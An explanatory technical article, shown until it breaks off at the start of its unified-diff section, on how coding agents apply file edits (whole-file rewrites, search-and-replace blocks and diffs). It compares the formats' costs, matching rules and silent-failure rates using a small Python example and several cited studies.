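# File-edit formats for coding agents, and why models edit best in the format they were trained on

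## How a coding agent turns a model's output into a changed file

A coding agent is a software system in which a large language model reads files, runs commands and changes code, often for many steps without human intervention. The model produces only text. A program around it, which developers call the harness, offers the model a set of tools, carries out the tool calls it writes, and returns the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and compares the source code of eleven harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source program Aider.

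A model cannot open a file and type into it, so it writes each change in an agreed form, called the edit format, that the harness can carry out. Four formats are common. In a whole-file rewrite, the model outputs the complete new text of the file. In a search-and-replace edit, it quotes the old text and gives the new text. A unified diff, the format that the version-control program git prints, marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign. OpenAI's editing tool, apply_patch, uses its own diff format, without line numbers. Barbaste and colleagues count eight distinct editing strategies in the eleven systems they examine, and most are variations on quoting old text and replacing it.

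Some harnesses give different models different formats. According to *Editing format*, a page in Aider's documentation, whole-file rewrites are the easiest for a model to produce but use many tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). Aider therefore gives each popular model the format that works best for it, and uses whole-file rewrites for models it has no settings for.

### An eleven-line example

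Suppose a web shop has this Python file, `cart.py`. The numbers on the left are not part of it.

```
 1  def subtotal(items):
 2      total = 0
 3      for i in items:
 4          total += i.price
 5      return total
 6
 7  def weight(items):
 8      total = 0
 9      for i in items:
10          total += i.grams
11      return total
```

The task is to change `total = 0` to `total = 0.0` only in `weight()`, on line 8. Line 2 is identical, so an edit in any format has to include something that picks out line 8. This is the edit's anchor, the text, line number or name that identifies where in the file the edit belongs.

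Repeated text like this is a common problem. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), a program wrote 97 search-and-replace edits from the known correct answers, so model error could not have caused any failures. Eleven edits still failed, all because the quoted old text occurred more than once in the document.

### The path of one edit

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex harness works. Codex sends the model a prompt that contains instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. Each tool typically has a name, a plain-English description and a schema, which gives the names and types of the fields a call must contain. The model then produces either a tool call or a message to the user. If it produces a tool call, Codex runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user.

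With the search-and-replace tool from Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documentation, the same loop on `cart.py` starts with the model writing a call that contains the command `view` and the file's path. The harness reads the file and returns its text, in Anthropic's example with a number before each line, much as in the listing above. The model has only this copy, which doesn't change if a colleague or an automatic formatter later edits `cart.py`. The model also has to leave out the line numbers when it quotes the file, since they exist only in the copy.

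Next the model writes the edit itself:

```json
{
  "command": "str_replace",
  "path": "cart.py",
  "old_str": "def weight(items):\n    total = 0",
  "new_str": "def weight(items):\n    total = 0.0"
}
```

The `\n` stands for a line break. The old text includes line 7 as well as line 8 because `def weight(items):` occurs only once in the file, which shows which `total = 0` to change.

Ronacher (2026) stresses in *Better Models* that tool calls are text, although this one looks like a command in a programming language. The model writes the braces and field names token by token, as it writes prose, following a convention it picked up from examples in training. The result may not fit the schema unless the provider uses constrained decoding, which rules out invalid text while the model writes.

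The harness now parses the call and checks its fields against the schema. If they match, it passes the call to the applier, the part of the harness that finds the place in the file and makes the change. Anthropic publishes a sample applier, a short Python function that counts how often the old text occurs in the file. If the text occurs exactly once, the function replaces it and saves the file. Otherwise, it returns an error and leaves the file unchanged. Here the text occurs once, so the applier changes line 8, and the harness reports back that the replacement succeeded at exactly one location.

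If the model had quoted only `total = 0`, there would have been two matches. The error message Anthropic suggests for that case includes the number of matches and a request for more context. Once that message is in the conversation, the model can send a second call with a longer quotation.

A retry of this kind takes little extra work, but the failed call can still cause problems later. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, reports that failed calls in the code editor Cursor stay in the conversation, use up tokens and make the model's later decisions worse. Sometimes an agent goes completely off track after a failed call.

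### The edit format and the schema that carries it

The edit format is different from the tool schema, though the two are easily confused, and much of the evidence about editing errors makes sense only if they are distinguished. The format specifies how to express a change, for example by quoting the old text exactly and then giving the new text. The schema specifies which fields the tool call has, how they are named and how they nest.

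A model can send the same edit format through differently structured tool calls, or without a tool call. Barbaste and colleagues found the same patch format, which opens with the line `*** Begin Patch`, in both Codex and Aider. In Codex the patch goes through a tool, whereas Aider's instructions have the model write it directly in its reply. The structure of the tool call also varies for search-and-replace edits. Anthropic's documented tool has `old_str` and `new_str` at the top level of the call, whereas Pi, a small open-source agent, expects a list named `edits`, each entry of which holds an `oldText` and a `newText`. With either tool, the model must do the same work of copying the old lines exactly and choosing a passage that occurs only once.

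So a model can get one layer right and the other wrong. It can quote the file exactly but put the quotation in a field that does not exist, or fill in every field correctly but misquote the file by a single space.

### Three ways an edit goes wrong

A malformed edit breaks the rules of its format or schema, so the harness cannot read it. If the model sends the call above without a `path`, the harness has no file to open, even if the quoted text is correct. Aider's troubleshooting page, *File editing problems*, says users usually see the message "Failed to apply edit" because the model has written its changes in a format that Aider does not expect. Many harnesses try to recover from such errors. Aider accepts edits that are almost correct. Hermes, another system in *Harness Engineering*, converts the text "42" into the number 42 where a field requires a number. Its developers added this repair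 after seeing open models make the mistake.

In a failed match, the edit is well formed, but the applier cannot find its anchor in the file, or finds it more than once when it must be unique. For example, an edit that quotes only `total = 0` fails if that line appears twice. A match also fails if the quoted text has a tab where the file has four spaces, or if that part of the file has changed since the model read it.

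In a lossy edit, the applier changes the file without reporting an error, but code that should have stayed the same is missing, altered or in the wrong place. Suppose a more lenient applier takes the first match when there are several. The model quotes `total = 0`, the applier changes line 2, and the harness reports success. `subtotal()` now starts from 0.0, while `weight()`, the intended target, still starts from 0. Anthropic advises developers to check the file's syntax after an edit, but this file passes because it is valid Python. Tests may well pass too, because Python treats 0 and 0.0 as equal. But if the shop stores its prices as `Decimal`, Python's type for exact decimal arithmetic, adding a price to 0.0 raises an error, so `subtotal()` fails whenever there is an item in the cart.

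This makes lossy edits the worst of the three. A malformed edit or a failed match leaves the file untouched and produces an error, which triggers a retry. After a lossy edit, neither the user nor the model learns that anything is wrong, and the model continues from a false report of success. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) draws the same distinction between clean and silent failures, and points out that the usual safeguards miss silent ones because an automatic rollback needs an error to trigger it and a test catches the damage only if it covers the damaged code.

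Althoubi also measured how often edits fail silently, by writing 640 edits to 224 Python files in several formats and then changing the files in the way that real files change between reading and editing. The correct result of each edit was fixed in advance. When the file had shifted by a single line, edits that gave line numbers silently damaged 99.1% of files. Edits that named a function and replaced it whole hit the wrong function of the same name 12.7% of the time, even in unchanged files. Search-and-replace edits with exact matching never landed silently in the wrong place if the applier refused ambiguous matches. The rate rose to 2% when the applier took the first match, so a format's safety depends partly on the applier's rules.

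These figures describe what happens once an anchor is stale or ambiguous. They do not measure how often models produce such anchors, since Althoubi built nearly all the edits artificially and tried only nine from a real model. They do show how error statistics can mislead. A harness that counts failed tool calls will miss every lossy edit, and a lenient applier can lower the error count while damaging more files.

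### How training gives a model practice in one shape

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents and code. The training that follows is called post-training, and for coding models much of it is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task inside a harness, tests or other checks score the outcome, and the training algorithm makes the steps of the better attempts more probable. Those steps include every tool call, down to the field names, so a model that has solved thousands of tasks with an edit tool that has an `old_str` field has had a lot of practice at filling in that field.

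Some developers reward well-formed tool calls directly. The scoring scheme in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) includes tool-call accuracy, which detects calls that fail because of missing or incorrect parameters. In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2026) checks the format of tool calls at every turn of an attempt and penalizes the tokens that make up an invalid call. To reduce the mismatch between training and deployment, the Cursor Research Team (2026), in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, trained its model in the same harness that its customers run, with equivalent tools.

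A company can do that if it owns both the model and the harness. Anyone who builds a harness around somebody else's model gets a model that was trained in a different harness. According to Heule and Katz, OpenAI trains its models to edit with patches and Anthropic with string replacement. How well does a model's editing skill carry over to a tool that uses a different format?

There is reason to expect much of a model's skill with one edit tool to carry over to a similar one, because copying text exactly and choosing a passage that occurs only once are general abilities that don't depend on whether a field is named `old_str` or `oldText`. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the successful attempts had in common, and if they all used one tool, that includes its field names and nesting. The Qwen Team reports that models trained on a single tool-call template often overfit to it.

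Studies of whole harnesses give only indirect evidence about the effect of edit formats. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on attempts from four harnesses, then tested it on 500 real software issues in those four and in a fifth that was not used in training. In the familiar harnesses, the two versions of the training raised the share of solved issues by an estimated 0.48 and 0.77 percentage points. Neither produced a significant gain in the unfamiliar one, but the gains in the familiar harnesses were so small that this is weak evidence of a failure to transfer. The choice of harness made a much larger difference, with average solve rates ranging from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands, another open-source agent. Those two differ in their prompts, search commands and feedback as well as in how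 they take edits, so we can't tell how much of the gap the edit format caused.

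## Whole-file rewrites

The simplest way to change a file is to write it all out again and have the harness save the result over the old version. For the `cart.py` task, the model's output looks like this:

```python
def subtotal(items):
    total = 0
    for i in items:
        total += i.price
    return total

def weight(items):
    total = 0.0
    for i in items:
        total += i.grams
    return total
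```

Only one of the eleven lines is new. The model also has to name the file, and in the version that Aider's *Edit formats* page describes, it puts the path just above the code. The applier doesn't have to find quoted text or check line numbers, so matching can't fail, and nearly any output counts as well formed.

### What a three-line change costs

This simplicity requires more output. As an example, assume a 1,000-line file has 35 characters per line and needs changes to three lines. Sanger (2024), in *Editing Files at 1000 Tokens per Second*, puts a token at three to four characters, so each line is about 10 tokens. The example also assumes that output costs $15 per million tokens and that the model writes 50 tokens a second. The comparison is a search-and-replace edit that quotes the three old lines and two neighboring lines, writes those five lines again with the changes, and needs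 50 more tokens for the path and field names.

| | Whole-file rewrite | Search-and-replace edit |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code in the output | 1,000 | 10 |
| Output tokens | 10,000 | 150 |
| Cost of output | 15 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Writing time | 200 seconds | 3 seconds |

Forty such edits would cost $6 as rewrites, or 9 cents as search-and-replace. In a harness that appends every call to the prompt, as Codex does, the rewrites would also add 400,000 tokens of near-identical code for the model to read.

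A rewrite gets longer with the size of the file, whereas a search-and-replace edit gets longer with the size of the change. For a file as short as `cart.py`, the two are about the same length.

### Why the failures are hard to see

The model can drop or alter any line it copies. If it miscopies one line in 10,000 and errors are independent, a rewrite damages at least one unchanged line about 0.1% of the time for `cart.py` and about 9.5% of the time for the 1,000-line file. Real errors probably cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the risk grows with file length.

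Some of the damage comes from abbreviation. A model might answer the `cart.py` request like this:

```python
# ... subtotal() stays the same ...

def weight(items):
    total = 0.0
    for i in items:
        total += i.grams
    return total
```

A colleague would know to keep `subtotal()`, but a harness that saves this text as the new `cart.py` deletes the function. The file is still valid Python, so nothing fails until another part of the shop calls `subtotal()`. According to Aider, the GPT-4 Turbo models tended to replace large sections of code with comments like this. Sanger saw GPT-4 do the same, and also delete commented-out code and tidy lines unrelated to the request.

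In a milder case, described in the Cursor forum post *Does LM Return Entire File When Making a One-Line Change?*, a user asked for broken links to be fixed. The links were fixed, but every curly quotation mark in the files had also become straight. The user suspected that the model was rewriting whole files. That would explain the change, but any format in which the model retypes the affected lines could also cause it.

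A rewrite can also undo somebody else's work. Suppose a colleague fixes `subtotal()` after the model has read `cart.py`, and the model then rewrites the file to change `weight()`. The model's copy still has the old `subtotal()`, so the harness overwrites the fix. A search-and-replace edit to `weight()` would have left the fix alone. Unless the harness checks whether the file has changed since the model read it, the overwrite raises no error.

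### A test on configuration files

Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, measured how often models make mistakes when they rewrite a file to make a trivial change. The files held settings for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, and were written in YAML, a text format in which indentation affects meaning. Each of the 83 tasks changed one value, such as a memory limit or the number of copies of a service. The prompt stated the exact change, gave a worked example and told the model to change nothing else, so the model didn't have to work out what to edit.

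Gemini 3.7 Flash, a small model from Google, and Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger one from Anthropic, attempted every task five times in each format, for 415 attempts per model and format. A program then compared the fields of the old and new files, and accepted a file whose layout had changed if all its values were right. Davineni ran the same test with unified diffs, using a strict applier that rejected any diff whose line numbers or surrounding text did not match the file.

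| Model and format | Correct | Rejected | Wrong, with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, whole file | 2.4% | 0% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, whole file | 97.6% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, unified diff | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, unified diff | 1.2% | 98.8% | 0% |

The whole-file failures were all lossy, while the strict-diff failures were all rejections. Flash made changes throughout the file, with an average of 921 changed lines when two would have been enough (one removed and one added). A harness could catch this by comparing the output with the original before saving.

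Sonnet's mistakes are harder to catch, and a developer who tried each task once could easily have missed them. It averaged 2.04 changed lines, and its ten failures were on six tasks that it got right on other attempts. In five of those six, it sometimes dropped the field it was supposed to change.

The unified-diff success rates are low mostly because the applier was strict. Letting the models retry up to twice after an error raised success only to 9.2% for Flash and 10.8% for Sonnet. Davineni then collected another 415 diffs from Sonnet and ran them through several appliers. A strict applier applied 2.7% of them correctly. An applier that ignored the line numbers and searched for the quoted content applied 67.5% correctly and put none in the wrong place.

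When Davineni set GNU patch, a standard Unix tool, to tolerate mismatches in the surrounding text, it applied 96.4% of the diffs, but only 82.4% correctly. The other 14.0% changed the wrong thing without an error, and that share rose to 20.2% when the tool also ignored differences in spacing. This happens because, as with `total = 0` in `cart.py`, several services can have an identical line such as `cpu: 100m`, and the tool may change the wrong one. Lenient application therefore made most of the rejected diffs apply correctly, but turned some of the rest into lossy edits. Even then, Sonnet was more accurate when it rewrote the whole file.

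To reach that accuracy, whole-file rewrites used about 9,300 output tokens per edit, compared with about 200 for a diff. But almost all the diffs failed under strict rules, so they took more tokens per correct edit than the rewrites did, roughly 16,700. At GNU patch's rate of 82.4%, that figure would drop to about 240, but a user would then have to find the misplaced edits.

Long files can also exceed the output limit. In an early run, Davineni capped the output at 4,000 tokens, less than half of what the main file needed. The cap cut off Sonnet's rewrites, so Sonnet scored 2.4% instead of 97.6%. A harness that saves a truncated rewrite loses the end of the file.

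About 80 of the 83 tasks edit the same file, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other files, let alone to program code. Davineni prefers to have the model name only the resource, the field and the new value, and have a program replace just those characters. The program got all 415 edits right, but Davineni gave it the correct instructions without using a model, so the result doesn't measure how reliably a model would write them.

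### When quoting old code costs as much

Rewriting a whole file does not always use more tokens. In *Cascaded Code Editing*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two DeepSeek models on the 225 programming exercises in Aider's polyglot benchmark, using three edit formats. The models had two attempts at each exercise, the second with feedback on what had gone wrong.

| Format | DeepSeek-V3: solved | DeepSeek-V3: output tokens | DeepSeek-R1: solved |
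|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 56.0% | 357,100 | 67.6% |
| Search-and-replace | 55.6% | 352,500 | 65.8% |
| Unified diff | 52.4% | 381,200 | 64.0% |

DeepSeek-V3's scores with whole files and search-and-replace differ by one exercise, and search-and-replace saved only 1.3% of the tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute the small saving to what they call the "Context Tax". A search-and-replace edit contains the old code as well as the new, plus any extra lines needed to make the quotation unique, such as `def weight(items):` in the `cart.py` edit.

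File size explains the apparent conflict with the 67-fold difference in the cost example. DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 1,600 tokens per exercise with whole files, counting both attempts, so the files must have been short. Davineni's main file took 9,300 tokens to write out once, and a diff needed about a fiftieth of that. The diff format's overhead matters when an edit covers much of a short file, but it can't cancel the savings on a small change to a long one.

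### One model sketches, another writes the file

Some developers keep the whole-file rewrite but give the copying to a cheaper model. A strong model reads the code and writes a sketch that contains the new code but omits most of the unchanged code. A smaller, faster model then acts as the applier, merging the sketch into the original and outputting the full file. The strong model no longer has to quote anything exactly, because the small model finds where each piece belongs.

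Wang and colleagues illustrate the savings with a toy example. A large model takes 2.5 seconds to write a 50-token file. If the large model instead writes a 20-token sketch in 1 second and a small model uses it to write the 50-token file in 0.2 seconds, the total is 1.2 seconds, less than half the time, even though the two models write 70 tokens between them.

An applier that is a language model can also drop or damage code. In one case, the strong model had correctly sketched changes to two functions, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, an open model from Alibaba, applied them but dropped or damaged two other functions. Such errors were more common with longer code. Before any special training, the 14B version's share of exactly correct merges fell by 52% as the original code grew from about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens.

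Wang and colleagues therefore trained the small models on up to 118,280 examples of merging. With DeepSeek-R1 writing the sketches and the untrained 7B model merging them, the pair solved 46.7% of Aider's exercises. Training on merging alone raised that to 65.8%, and mixing in general coding examples raised it to 68.9%, slightly above the 67.6% that R1 reached by rewriting files itself. The 14B version reached 75.1% and cut total time by 13% and cost by 19%. With DeepSeek-V3 as the strong model, the same 14B version produced similar savings but solved slightly fewer exercises than V3 did alone (54.2% against 56.0%).

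These results show how much training on one specific editing task can help, at least for small models. Aider's architect mode uses a related division of labor, in which one model describes the changes in plain text and another turns them into whole-file or search-and-replace edits.

### Cursor's apply model

In 2024, Cursor used two models to edit files. According to Sanger, a frontier model planned the change in a chat window, and a version of Meta's Llama 3 70B that Cursor had trained for the job wrote out the whole file at about 1,000 tokens a second. At that speed, the 10,000-token rewrite in the cost example would take 10 seconds instead of 200, though Cursor was still working on handling files that long.

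The speed came from a method Sanger calls speculative edits. A language model normally writes one token at a time, but it can check a run of proposed tokens much faster than write them. Most of a rewritten file repeats the original, so a simple program can guess what comes next. The model accepts the guesses until one is wrong, writes its own text there, and carries on. This produces the same output as an ordinary rewrite, up to nine times faster.

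Cursor did not use diffs, which are shorter, because Sanger found that most models of the time wrote them inaccurately. He suggested three reasons. A longer output gives the model more computation to work out the answer. Models are bad at counting lines, which a standard diff requires. And they have probably seen far more complete files than diffs in training, especially in post-training.

The third reason is that every code model gets practice writing complete files during training, whichever edit tool its developer prefers. That may be part of why whole files worked best for early GPT models in Aider's benchmarks, and why Sonnet 5 handled them well even though Anthropic, according to Heule and Katz, trains its models on string replacement. Sanger also suspected that post-training explained why Claude models rewrote files better than GPT-4. Claude models were used to writing thousands of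 lines in their replies, whereas GPT-4 tended to abbreviate. Sanger did not test either explanation.

The test set in Sanger's post for Cursor contained about 450 edits to files under 400 lines. Sanger reported no comparison on longer files, so the results can't show at what length diffs would start to outperform full rewrites. _can1357 (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, quotes the post as saying that full rewrites beat Aider-style diffs in files under 400 lines. The post doesn't make that claim, and mentions 400 lines only to describe the test set.

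Diffs beat whole-file rewrites in some comparisons on the short files. Claude 3 Opus, using a modified version of Aider's diff format, was more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo rewriting whole files, and slightly more accurate than Cursor's own trained model. The grader was also Claude 3 Opus, which Sanger thought probably favored Claude's output. Cursor did not use the Claude diffs because they were too slow, and it had no way to add speculative edits to Anthropic's models.

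## Search-and-replace edits

In a search-and-replace edit, the model doesn't reproduce most of the file, so it can't damage those parts by miscopying them, as it can in a whole-file rewrite. But it has to quote the old passage exactly and choose one that occurs only once.

### Text blocks and tool calls

Models send these edits either as marked-up text or as a tool call. In Aider, the model writes the edit as plain text in its reply. For the `cart.py` task, which changes the starting value in `weight()`, the block looks like this:

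````
cart.py
```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
def weight(items):
    total = 0
=======
def weight(items):
    total = 0.0
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```
````

The file path comes first, followed by a fence of three backticks. Inside the fence, the old text is separated from the new by marker lines similar to those git writes into a file when changes conflict. Aider calls this format "diff", although it has none of the plus signs, minus signs or line numbers of a git diff.

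The model can also send the same edit as a tool call, such as the `str_replace` call shown earlier, where `old_str` holds the SEARCH half and `new_str` the REPLACE half. Tool calls are usually written in JSON, so the model has to write line breaks as `\n` and put a backslash before every quotation mark in the code, which turns `print("Hey", name)` into `print(\"Hey\", name)`. A text block needs no such escaping, but the applier can misread it if the file contains marker lines, for example from an unresolved git conflict.

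To add a line in either form, the model quotes a neighboring line and repeats it with the addition. In an example from Aider's documentation, the model quotes `from flask import Flask` and replaces it with `import math` followed by the same line. To delete code, the model leaves the new text empty.

Formats that look alike can differ in ways that matter to a parser. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommends the search-and-replace format from Aider's benchmark as an alternative to apply_patch, and reports a high success rate with it. But the guide prints the arrows the opposite way round:

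| | Aider | OpenAI's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Before the old text | `<<<<<<< SEARCH` | `>>>>>>> SEARCH` |
| Between old and new | `=======` | `=======` |
| After the new text | `>>>>>>> REPLACE` | `<<<<<<< REPLACE` |
| Closing fence | Yes | No |

OpenAI presents the format as Aider's, so the reversed arrows are probably a mistake. Either direction works as long as the prompt and the applier agree. But if a developer copied OpenAI's example into a prompt and kept an applier that accepts only Aider's markers, a model that followed the example would produce only malformed edits, even if it quoted the file perfectly. A model that had seen many git conflicts in training might also write the arrows in git's direction, even if the prompt showed the opposite.

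Aider has a variant called "diff-fenced" that moves the file path inside the fence. It uses this variant mainly for Google's Gemini models because they often get the usual fencing wrong.

OpenAI had similar success with a format that puts the old and new code between tags such as `<old_code>` and `</old_code>`. It notes that both formats avoid line numbers and give the exact old and new code, with a clear boundary between them.

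### Finding the one right place

The applier searches the file for the old text and, in Anthropic's sample code, rejects the edit unless it finds exactly one match. To make the match unique, the `cart.py` edit quotes `def weight(items):` along with `total = 0`. The extra line can also follow the line being changed. For example, to change `for i in items:` on line 9, the model can also quote line 10, because only `weight()` adds up grams.

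An edit can corrupt a file even when the old text matches only once. Anthropic's sample code searches for the old text anywhere in the file, even in the middle of a line. After the edit to `weight()`, line 8 reads `total = 0.0`, which still begins with `total = 0`. If the harness ran the same call again, perhaps after a lost connection, it would find one match and turn the line into `total = 0.0.0`, which is not valid Python. Including the line break after the `0` in the old text prevents this.

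When the search text matches in several places, some appliers change the first match. *Copy-as-Decode* used such an applier for its 97 program-written edits, and the results varied by document type.

| Documents | Edits | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, such as meeting notes | 31 | 25 (81%) |
| Python | 33 | 31 (94%) |
| JavaScript | 33 | 30 (91%) |

In all 11 failures, the applier changed the wrong copy of a repeated passage. Anthropic's sample applier would have rejected all of these lossy edits.

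No model wrote the edits, so the experiment measures only the format and its applier. A model could do worse than the overall 89% by misquoting the file, or better by including more context. The program could have avoided the failures without changing the format, by adding neighboring lines until each quotation was unique. That would have reduced the format's token savings. The edits averaged 48 tokens, compared with 68 for unified diffs and 274 for complete documents.

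*Diffs vs. Whole Files* (Andrejev, 2026) uses the first-match rule because refusing ambiguous edits would make every short, generic quotation fail. Andrejev warns that the rule can silently change the wrong copy of the quoted text, and suspects that it caused some of the failures in the experiment.

That experiment trained two small models to edit Dart code for mobile apps. One version of each model learned to write whole files, and another learned to make search-and-replace edits. Andrejev then checked whether the finished code passed Dart's static analysis, which looks for errors without running the program.

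| Model | Whole file | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow-Pony, 100 million parameters | 80.2% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 500 million parameters | 90.0% | 50.1% |

The search-and-replace versions did much worse even though their training set had about ten times as many tokens. Most of their failures came in runs that ended normally, so rejected edits can't explain the gap. These models are tiny by current standards and had to make as many as 20 edits in a row without feedback from tests, but the result still suggests that training on a format does not by itself make a model good at it.

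### Copying to the character

An exact applier treats even straight and curly quotation marks as different text, so the model has to reproduce oddities it would normally correct. If a comment in the file contains the misspelling "recieve", the match fails if the model corrects it when quoting the comment. For that case, Anthropic suggests an error message that contains only an instruction to check the text and try again. The message doesn't identify the wrong character, so the model may have to reread the file to find it.

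In 2024, Anthropic tried several ways of specifying edits while building an agent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found string replacement, which requires the model to quote the existing text exactly, the most reliable, but did not publish figures for the other methods.

*CODESTRUCT* (2026) gives an idea of how often such edits fail. It ran six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and searched the logs for failed string replacements.

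| Model | Failed edits per issue |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2 |

The stronger models failed about once per issue, and the two smaller Qwen3 models failed more than ten times as often. The causes are less clear, because *CODESTRUCT* attributes the failures to exact matching and whitespace differences but also reports that the logs contained no messages about duplicated or missing text. The failure count comes from a search for `str_replace` followed by "error" or "fail", so it may include lines that only mention an error.

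Failed matches may raise a capable model's costs more than they lower its solve rate. GPT-5-mini solved 62.0% of the issues with a tool that edits functions and classes by name. With string replacement and the same tool for reading code, it solved 60.6%, and the total cost rose from $102 to $141.

Weaker models can get stuck repeating failed edits. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) examined 4,000 attempts at the same 500 issues by four models in two harnesses. It found edits whose old text was missing from the file, matched several places, or was identical to the new text. In one attempt, Devstral, a small open model, sent `str_replace` commands for the same file 183 times without success, until it reached the cost limit.

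Failed matches were more common in attempts that didn't solve the issue, but they may not be why those attempts failed, since hard issues also lead to more editing.

### Whitespace-tolerant and fuzzy matching

Many appliers try to apply an edit even when its search text only nearly matches the file. The mildest method ignores differences in spacing. If the model quotes line 8 of `cart.py` with a tab instead of four spaces, a whitespace-tolerant applier still finds the line.

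The applier then has to indent the new text correctly, since indentation is part of Python's syntax. Zubiaga's *assistant edit tool*, a change to the code editor Zed, accepts a match only if every line's indentation is off by the same amount. Suppose `weight()` sits inside a class, so that every line has four more spaces than in the model's quotation. The applier accepts the match and adds four spaces to each line of the replacement.

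Aider's applier takes a similar approach, according to the documentation of a Go port on pkg.go.dev. It first looks for an exact match, then for one that differs only by a uniform amount of leading whitespace. If both fail, it drops any stray blank line at the start of the quotation and tries both again. Finally, it handles quotations in which the model replaced some of the code with `...`. Aider's source also contains a fuzzy-matching step that never runs.

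Fuzzy matching accepts text that is similar but not identical to the quotation. The applier gives each candidate passage a similarity score, usually between 0 and 1, and takes the best one if its score is above a threshold. This allows an edit to succeed despite small misquotations, but it can also pick the wrong passage.

Suppose a colleague renames `weight()` to `total_grams()` after the model has read `cart.py`. The model's edit still quotes `def weight(items):` and the line below it. By the similarity measure in Python's `difflib` library, the renamed function scores 0.78 against that quotation, but `subtotal()` scores 0.82. A fuzzy applier with a threshold of 0.8 therefore replaces the first two lines of the file:

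```python
def weight(items):
    total = 0.0
    for i in items:
        total += i.price
    return total
```

Now `subtotal()` is gone, and a function called `weight()` adds up prices. The file is valid Python, and the harness reports success. An exact applier would have rejected the edit, and the model could have read the file again and found the new name.

Some harnesses combine many matching rules. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries up to nine and stops at the first that finds a match. The first rule requires an exact match, and the second ignores spaces at the ends of lines. The third is much looser. It looks for the first and last lines of the quotation and, if several passages fit, requires a similarity of only 0.3 for the text between them. Later rules ignore indentation or undo escaping errors, such as a literal `\n` where the file has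 a line break. Because the third rule comes before some that only ignore spacing, the agent can accept a loose match without checking for a closer one.

### Measuring silent failures

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi measured how often each kind of matching puts an edit in the wrong place. For each edit, Althoubi first wrote the intended final file. A program then expressed the change in each format, and altered the indentation or shifted lines to imitate a file that had changed since the model read it. An edit counted as correct only if the applier's output equaled the intended file. There were 23,040 trials across all the formats and alterations.

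| Format and matching rule | Correct, no alteration | Correct, altered | Silent failure, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-and-replace, exact | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search-and-replace, whitespace-tolerant | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Search-and-replace, fuzzy | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Range of line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Whole function, by name | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% (without alteration) |

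Exact matching rejected 82.4% of the altered edits. Fuzzy matching rejected none, so all of its errors were silent. The success rates depend on the alterations Althoubi chose, so the comparison between matching rules is more informative than the rates themselves.

Althoubi concludes that formats that quote the file are safe and formats that give a position or a name are not. The paper states that search-and-replace edits never fail silently, but its own results for fuzzy matching contradict this. The claim holds for exact and whitespace-tolerant matching, provided the applier refuses ambiguous matches.

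An edit that gives only a position, such as "insert after line 12", contains nothing for the applier to check against the file. Anthropic's text editor has an `insert` command of this kind, as well as `str_replace`, which is a safer way to add a line.

Silent failures with fuzzy matching rose from 2.3% to 39.3% when one edit changed several places. Each quotation in these edits was shorter and resembled more parts of the file. Exact and whitespace-tolerant matching had no silent failures in either case.

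The applier's policy also affects the rate of silent failures. When the applier took the first of several matches, the rate rose to 2% with exact matching and 2.3% with whitespace-tolerant matching. Both rates are far below the rate for line numbers, so the format makes the larger difference, but a benchmark that reports only the format omits part of the explanation for its results.

Althoubi also built a more cautious applier, Robust-Apply. It rejects very short quotations, then looks for a unique match, first exact and then whitespace-tolerant. If there is none, it accepts a fuzzy match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and beats the next-best candidate by at least 0.20. It made only one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it correctly applied only 51% of altered single-place edits, compared with 98% for ordinary fuzzy matching.

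Those thresholds would have prevented the damage to `subtotal()`, whose score of 0.82 is too low. But they also block harmless repairs. Suppose the file hasn't changed and the model only drops a letter, quoting `def weight(item):` instead of `def weight(items):`. By the same `difflib` measure, the right place scores 0.98 and `subtotal()` scores 0.80. The margin is 0.18, so Robust-Apply would reject the edit even though it ranked the right place first.

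A rejected edit only has to be retried, so Althoubi suggests exact or whitespace-tolerant matching as the simplest safe default and recommends aggressive fuzzy matching only where tests or a review will reliably catch a wrong edit.

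## Unified diffs

A unified diff quotes old code and gives new code, as a search-and-replace edit does, but it mixes the two line by line and also states where in the file they belong. For the `cart.py` task, it looks like this:

```diff
--- a/cart.py
+++ b/cart.py
@@ -5,7 +5,7 @@
     return total
 
 def weight(items):
-    total = 0
+    total = 0.0
     for i in items:
         total += i.grams
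     return total
```

The first two lines name the old and new versions of the file. The `@@` line is the header of a hunk, one continuous block of changes. Besides the lines marked minus or plus, the hunk contains unchanged lines, called context, each with an extra space in front. A diff normally has three context lines on each side of a change. Line 6 of `cart.py` is blank, so it appears in the diff as a line with a single space.

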